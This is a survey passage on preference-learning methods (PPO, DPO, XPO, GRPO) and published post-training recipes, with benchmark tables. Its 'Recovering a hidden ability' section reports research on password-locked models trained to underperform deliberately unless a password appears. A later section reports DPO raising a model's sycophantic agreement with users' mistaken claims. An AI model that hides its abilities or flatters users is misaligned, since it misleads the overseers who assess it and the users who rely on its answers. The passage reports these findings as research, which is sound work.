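In the A, B, C example, comparisons of A with B fix only the ratio of their probabilities and leave C's probability open. HyPO keeps that probability near its original value, whereas XPO raises it so that the policy writes C and a rater can judge it. If C is good, the policy has found a better response, and if it is bad, the new labels lower its probability again. Offline DPO also leaves C's probability open, but it gets no new labels to correct a bad guess. If a learned reward model supplies the labels, exploration may lead the policy to responses that the reward model overrates.

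Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the candidate policies, rather than how well the reference policy covers them. This coverage constant is at most 2 in the two-response example, but it can be enormous for long texts unless the candidate policies have a lot in common.

In a small experiment starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, three rounds of XPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the exploration term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift the win rates by 3 to 4 points, so both gains could be due to chance.

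### Dialogue and competitive programming

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and code. The dialogue results favour PPO, though not always by much. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses in 57% of comparisons and preferred the chosen responses in 22%. For DPO, the figures were 55% and 24%. On SafeRLHF, starting from the first-generation Llama 7B, 98.6% of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 93.1% of DPO's and 100% of repeated DPO's. PPO's helpfulness score was 0.66, while both DPO versions scored below −2.6.

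The differences were larger on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For repeated DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, which were labelled using the test results. If all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner. The table gives the percentage of problems that Code Llama solved within five attempts.

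| Model size | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 7B | Repeated DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13B | Fine-tuning only | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 13B | Repeated DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34B | Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 34B | Repeated DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
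| 34B | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

PPO gave no improvement at 7 billion parameters but more than doubled the success rate on competition problems at 34 billion. One would expect this if PPO mainly brings out ability a model already has, because a larger model writes more correct programs for training to reinforce.

Repeated DPO never beat fine-tuning alone, perhaps partly because it lost much of the benefit of learning from the model's own successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, five attempts all fail in 95% of cases, so on hard problems most of the preferred answers would have come from the dataset rather than the model.

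CodeContests has harder problems. Under its 10@1k measure, a model writes 1,000 programs per problem, tries them on the public tests and submits ten for the hidden tests. With PPO, Code Llama 34B solved 22.4% of the test problems. Xu and colleagues compare this with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system that also grouped similar programs before choosing which to submit.

PPO raised Code Llama's score by 7.2 points, from 15.2% with fine-tuning alone to 22.4%. The 6-point rise over AlphaCode doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because the two systems started from different models, and AlphaCode wrote both Python and C++ while Code Llama wrote only Python. On the validation problems, PPO raised Code Llama's score from 10.3% to 19.7%, slightly below AlphaCode's 21.0%.

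A model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved no CodeContests problems and often produced meaningless code. A model trained with repeated DPO solved 3.2%. The fall from 15.2% to zero looks more like a training failure than a limit on what DPO can elicit. Later work also makes a general limit unlikely, since online and semi-online DPO performed about as well as GRPO on tasks with checkable answers.

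PPO needed careful tuning too. With batches of 64, a basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the fine-tuned 34B model's score. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4%. Larger batches may have helped partly because they contained more correct programs. If every problem had a success rate of 1%, a batch of 64 would contain no correct program 53% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a batch of 512.

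None of the code results involved a learned reward. Unlike a learned reward model, unit tests don't have to extrapolate, although weak tests can pass a faulty program. The code experiments therefore show how much a model can gain from fresh samples and nearly perfect feedback, but they don't show that an explicit reward model brings out more ability than an implicit reward.

### How much the algorithm matters with a learned reward

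*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods using learned rewards. The study trained Tulu 2 13B with each method on each of five preference datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO used the same prompts. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across six categories of tests.

| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO |
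|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's coding lead is only partly evidence of better elicitation, because more than half of it comes from DPO making the model worse. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding. Across the five datasets, PPO raised this to an average of 46.4, while DPO lowered it to 43.5. PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO lowered the safety score less than DPO did.

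The models' answers to maths problems are a clearer sign of elicitation. PPO-trained models were far more likely than DPO-trained ones to write out their reasoning, even without examples of this in the prompt. PPO may have reinforced a useful behaviour that the starting model already showed occasionally, though Ivison and colleagues suggest only that this behaviour could explain the reasoning gains.

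The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, the overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset, compared with 56.8 before training. The lowest scores came from the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which made the model much less safe. Even without them, scores varied by 4.8 points, several times PPO's average lead over DPO. The best results came from the version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness into one score.

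A better reward model improved the PPO-trained policy only slightly. With UltraFeedback as the training data, increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 73.6. Using the larger model to choose the best of several responses raised the starting policy's average by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. With PPO, however, the larger model raised the policy's average by only 0.6 points, from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain was in school maths, where GSM8K accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

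Ivison and colleagues rank extra unlabelled prompts last among the factors they compared. Prompts similar to the test problems helped when maths was the only goal but had little or no effect on overall performance.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

DPO trains only on stored responses, but it can produce a model that writes better ones. The strongest evidence for this comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a preference between two weak responses can improve a model that already writes better responses than either.

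The simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1.

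A contrast between two responses can do this because it gives training a direction but no stopping point. The number of headings can behave like the number of worked examples in the earlier shared-parameter case. If training triples a response's weight for each extra heading, a response with ten headings gains a factor of $3^7$, or 2,187, over one with three. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings would instead make exactly three headings more likely. The lack of a stopping point can also cause over-optimisation.

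Geng and colleagues then tested general ability. They started from the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B model. In every preference pair, the preferred response came from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model in the same family. No judge checked the individual pairs. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| DPO data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tulu after training |
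|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 preference data | Several larger models | 63.0 |

The weak pairs in the fourth row worked as well as the original data, which used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. This headline result isn't the best evidence of extrapolation, because Tulu could have learned some maths from Qwen 2.5 3B's preferred responses. Qwen was about as good as Tulu on average, and it scored 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against Tulu's 31.2%.

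The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models are more convincing. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2% on GSM8K, well below Tulu's 76.0%, yet training Tulu to prefer the 1.5B model's responses to the 0.5B model's raised its score to 79.8%. Imitation can't easily explain this. Tulu probably had some of the needed ability already, and training on the contrast made it use that ability more reliably. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it was trained with DPO to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model. Fine-tuning it on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7.

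Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple classifier in which a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. On average, training moves the student along

$$\theta_{\text{stronger}} - \theta_{\text{weaker}}$$

with both teacher vectors scaled to length one. Since the stronger teacher is closer to $\theta^*$, this difference points partly towards $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors also pull the student sideways. In high dimensions, those errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so a short move helps. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student in more than 2,000 dimensions.

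The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the best stopping point in this example raises the student's accuracy from 80.0% to only 80.2%. Adding the full difference vector lowers it to 71%. The theorem explains why weak pairs can help, but not why Tulu gained several points.

Training Tulu to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32B or 14B version lowered Tulu's average score, and both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good behaviour less likely, because even the rejected responses were much better than Tulu's own. Across the other pairs, a larger quality gap between the two responses generally led to better results, until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale.

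### Recovering a hidden ability

In most experiments, nobody knows how much ability a model has left to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding a known ability behind a password. They fine-tuned a model to perform well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without using the password, and took the model's performance with the password as the ceiling.

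When good demonstrations were available, fine-tuning on just one was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on demonstrations never brought code critiques, which explain why a program is wrong, up to the ceiling. The locked model had gained its skill at critiques from repeated DPO, which produced better critiques than imitating the reference ones did.

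To test elicitation without demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues sampled answers from the locked model and gave each one a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. They had difficulty getting PPO to work, so the results come from DPO, repeated DPO and expert iteration. In expert iteration, the model repeatedly attempts 640 problems and is then fine-tuned on the best 64 answers.

Expert iteration and repeated DPO both recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, as long as the locked model's visible behaviour started out good enough. Both methods did worse on MATH, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at maths. When the visible behaviour was random text, training recovered nothing.

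How often each method samples usable answers explains this pattern. Repeated DPO drew two answers to each of 1,100 problems and used only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. At a success rate of 1%, that gives about 22 usable pairs per round, and at 0.01% it gives about one every five rounds. Expert iteration would find six correct answers per round at 1%, and one every 16 rounds at 0.01%.

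These experiments show that DPO's loss can elicit ability when the samples come from the model itself and the labels are accurate. They provide no evidence about PPO or learned reward models. Elicitation may also be harder in models that were not deliberately locked. The locked models' weak behaviour came from a model trained to imitate the strong one, so some of their answers were still correct. A model that hides an ability for other reasons might never show it during training.

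### Sharpening or new ability

The success of reinforcement learning on maths and code has led researchers to debate whether it adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only sharpens existing ability, the trained model should do better than the original at $k = 1$ but have no advantage when $k$ is large.

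A trained model could even do worse than its base model when both get many attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves the second only 23% of the time. The average therefore falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

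Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with checkable rewards did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models did better when both had many. The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' correct solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could extend what the base models were able to solve.

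Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. With hundreds of attempts, a base model can sometimes guess a short numerical answer. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained model kept its advantage at large $k$. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for a base model's success on coding tasks, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

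Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks and periodically reset the reference policy. They reported gains on some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

Sharpening the skills a model already has can also give it new abilities. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and a model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will complete all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the model will complete the full solution about once in eight attempts. It has learned no new steps, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Longer training on varied tasks gives more time for such gains.

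Loss of diversity makes it harder for training to bring out more of a model's ability, because a policy that concentrates on familiar solutions stops producing the rare ones that training could build on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list this loss among the problems of reinforcement learning for reasoning. They also warn that better benchmark scores may come from peculiarities of the training process rather than better reasoning, which makes claims of new ability harder to check.

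When DPO is trained on the model's own samples, it is limited, like PPO, to solutions the model can already sample. Using stored solutions from a stronger source can avoid this limit, as in distillation, but the model may then be learning new abilities from the data rather than showing ones it already had.

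## Published training recipes

Developers who release a model often publish how they trained it. These accounts are observational evidence, and the models differ in data, size and budget as well as training method, so it is hard to tell how much the method contributed to a model's success. Comparisons within a single report are more useful because the team could change one stage and keep the others the same.

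### DPO in repeated rounds

Meta used PPO for Llama 2 and switched to DPO for Llama 3. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model. Until the fourth, the team used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the team fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response. After that, the team also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model.

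*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training without PPO. In each round, annotators compared responses from two recent models, and the team trained an explicit reward model on all the comparisons so far. The latest chat model then generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and the reward model picked the best one for fine-tuning. Each round ended with DPO, mostly on the newest comparisons, so that the responses in the training data resembled the model's own output.

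Llama 3 used both an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward. The reward model selected examples for the policy to imitate, which the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes as filtering, and no reinforcement learning followed. Annotators also labelled new responses in every round, which added information that offline DPO on an old data set lacks.

Meta's team also tried PPO and reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions such as word limits. The team gives no figures for this claim, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was or how well the team had tuned PPO.

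The team also had to modify DPO. The markers that open and close a message appear in both responses of a pair, so the loss pushes their probabilities up and down at once. The team suspected that this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, so they removed the markers from the loss. They also added a fine-tuning term for the preferred responses, partly to keep those responses from becoming less likely. Razin and colleagues later tested a similar term against this problem, which they call likelihood displacement.

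DPO on short texts alone didn't harm performance on long documents, provided that the fine-tuned model already handled them well. The team suspects that DPO made too few updates to do damage. Fine-tuning the largest model on code it had generated didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until the team ran the programs and used the results to correct or reject them.

### Does DPO restrict later exploration?

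In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, describes experiments with PPO, DPO and several variants of DPO. The final recipe was supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The preference pairs included responses from Tülu 3 models and from other developers' models.

The institute used the same order for OLMo 2. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the team added responses from development versions of the fine-tuned 7B and 13B models to the preference data. The team calls these data on-policy, but the training is still offline because the responses stay fixed while DPO changes the model.

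Meta changed the order for its next models. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality. Meta's stated reason is that fine-tuning and DPO can over-constrain a model, restricting what it explores during reinforcement learning. Meta reports that this lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths.

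The Llama 4 team dropped more than half of the fine-tuning data as too easy, and 95% for Behemoth, the largest model. During reinforcement learning, they kept filtering the prompts to leave only medium and hard ones. Meta published no ablation of the new order of training stages and named neither the reinforcement-learning algorithm nor the source of the reward.

*Olmo 3* (2025) directly tests DPO's effect on later training. The Allen Institute trained a 7B reasoning model with and without DPO before 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and IFEval.

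| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Reinforcement learning ended 2.2 points higher when it started from the DPO model. About a third of that advantage comes from GPQA, where the gap was 7.5 points. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically vary by about 1.5 points there, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But each row comes from a single training run, and a second run could give a different gap.

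The DPO model's outputs were less varied, as Meta's concern would predict. Yet on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, it was more likely than the fine-tuned model to find a correct answer within 32 attempts. Its training pairs followed the delta-learning method and included no responses from the model itself. Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, wrote every preferred response, and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. DPO may therefore have taught the model new solutions while making its outputs less varied overall.

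In a separate experiment, further fine-tuning a development model on just the preferred responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

Meta could still be right about Llama 4. Its concern covers fine-tuning as well as DPO, and every run in the OLMo comparison started from the same model, which had already been heavily fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples. The comparison shows that one kind of DPO helped a 7B model, but it doesn't test whether lighter fine-tuning would have left more for reinforcement learning to improve.

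### A side effect of contrast

For the OLMo 3 chat models, the institute first tried to improve its older preference data with a better judge and responses from stronger models. This brought no gain and sometimes made the trained model worse. The institute suspected that the responses had become too similar in quality. It fixed the problem by always including responses from weak models and using the worst response to each prompt as the rejected one.

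Strong contrasts can also teach unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often OLMo 3 7B agrees with a user's mistaken claim. The rate more than doubled after DPO, although, as the title indicates, the preference data were neutral on this point. DPO produced less of this agreement with the pairs judged by a GPT model than with the pairs from one strong and one weak model.

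Two models of very different size differ in many behaviours besides quality, and DPO can amplify any of these differences. In this released model, DPO changed a behaviour that its comparisons were not about. The higher rate also persisted through reinforcement learning. That stage trained on the model's own responses, which corrects an unwanted behaviour only if the reward penalises it.

### Reinforcement learning in OLMo 3

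The reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 3 builds on GRPO. A program checks maths answers, runs code against tests and checks whether responses follow precise instructions. For open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B acts as a judge and scores each response from 0 to 1.

The team discards a prompt's responses if they all receive the same reward, since they give GRPO no training signal. This saves computation on problems the model always solves, but it also removes problems the model never solves. Training therefore concentrates on abilities the model already shows sometimes.

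Generating fresh samples took the most compute. For the 32B reasoning model, the institute used 20 servers to generate responses and 8 to update the model, which spent about 75% of their time waiting. To speed this up, the institute sent new parameters to the generating servers mid-response, so the beginning and end of one response could come from slightly different policies. It reports up to four times the speed with no loss of accuracy. Small delays also did little harm in the controlled experiments with IPO and DPO.

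The team also left out the KL penalty and reported that this allowed larger updates without causing instability or over-optimisation. The results for the 32B reasoning model raise some doubt about whether it avoided over-optimisation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 69.1% to 78.6% with DPO, then fell to 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 69.1% after 2,300. Over the same steps, its score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows unfamiliar, precise instructions, rose from 34.4 to 68.1, and most maths scores improved.

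The decline on AlpacaEval could come from over-optimising the judge's scores or from a trade-off between chat and the other tasks. The 7B reasoning model's win rate rose slightly instead. In a smaller experiment, training only on precise instructions lowered the AlpacaEval score, while training on a mixture of tasks kept it high. The mixture also produced lower training rewards in each area without worse benchmark results, which the team interprets as a sign of less over-optimisation.

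### Explicit reward models in 2026

Programs can't check whether a chat response is helpful, so recent recipes still use learned reward models to judge helpfulness. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe in which the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores the policy's own responses. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, but the training doesn't use that data set's responses or human labels. A length penalty counteracts the tendency of responses to get longer.

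The Rufus-Air team also considered prompts from HelpSteer3. The reward model separated that data set's preferred and rejected responses by the widest average margin, which usually suggests a useful training signal, but the margin was a poor guide to how the model would behave during training. The HelpSteer3 instructions were more varied and complex, and the reward model scored the policy's own responses to them inconsistently.

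The team monitored the run by tracking reward on prompts from Arena-Hard, which weren't used for training. This can show when a policy has adapted too closely to its training prompts. But if the scores come from the same reward model used in training, this check can't detect the kinds of responses that the model overrates on both sets of prompts.

According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA mainly used RLHF with a generative reward model to train an "alignment teacher", a model that other models learn from. The reward model compares each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Gemma 4 31B and averages its scores over several criteria. In the previous recipe, it compared the policy's responses with one another. The fixed response keeps the standard stable, whereas comparing an improving policy's responses with one another raises it over time. However, the comparisons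 become less informative once the policy wins nearly all of them.

The number of responses sampled per prompt varies widely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists settings for five specialised models trained with reinforcement learning, from 8 responses per prompt for instruction following to 128 for tool use. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 8% with 8 responses and 72% with 128. Two of the five runs also added a bonus for keeping the model's choices varied, which makes rare solutions less likely to disappear.

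### Comparing the recipes

The table lists the main recipes in order of publication. "Checks" are programs that test whether an answer is correct or follows the instructions.

| Recipe | Training after the first fine-tuning | Who wrote the responses | Source of labels or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Rejection sampling, later followed by PPO | The model itself; the 70B model for smaller versions | Reward models for helpfulness and safety |
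| Llama 3 | Six rounds ending in DPO | Recent Llama 3 models | Annotators for DPO; a reward model for rejection sampling |
| Tülu 3 | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Tülu 3 and other models for DPO; the model itself afterwards | A language-model judge for DPO; checks afterwards |
| OLMo 2 | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Development versions and other models for DPO; the model itself afterwards | A language-model judge for DPO; checks afterwards |
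| Llama 4 | Online reinforcement learning, then light DPO | The model itself for reinforcement learning | Not disclosed |
| OLMo 3 (reasoning) | DPO, then a form of GRPO | Two Qwen3 models for DPO; the model itself afterwards | The larger Qwen3 model always preferred for DPO; checks and a judge afterwards |
| Rufus-Air | RLHF | The model itself | Skywork reward model |
| Nemotron 3.5 (alignment teacher) | Mainly RLHF | The model itself, compared with Gemma 4 | Generative reward model |

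Every recipe trains on the model's own responses at some stage, and most of those that use DPO combine it with another method. Several run DPO on fairly recent responses from the same model family, which makes the training closer to online than standard DPO is. OLMo 3 is an exception, but its DPO stage still produced clear gains. Developers seem to choose preference pairs for the contrast between the two responses as well as for their similarity to the model's own writing.

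None of these reports isolates the effect of an explicit reward. The OLMo 3 comparison comes closest to a test of DPO against reinforcement learning, but the two stages used different prompts, different sources of feedback and very different amounts of computation. Meta preferred DPO for Llama 3 partly for its simplicity, since the team regarded reinforcement learning as less stable and harder to scale. A team with better software for generating responses might have chosen differently.

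The recipes are also not fully independent of one another. OLMo 3 was trained on Qwen3 responses and used a Qwen3 judge, and Rufus-Air's reward model was built on Qwen3. The OLMo team attributes the Qwen3 models' lead on knowledge tests mainly to distillation from Qwen's largest model, which has little to do with the choice between PPO and DPO.

Teams don't report most of their unsuccessful runs, so a method missing from a report may have failed or never been tried. Because the leading closed developers disclose much less about their training, the published recipes provide little information about how the strongest current models learn from preferences.
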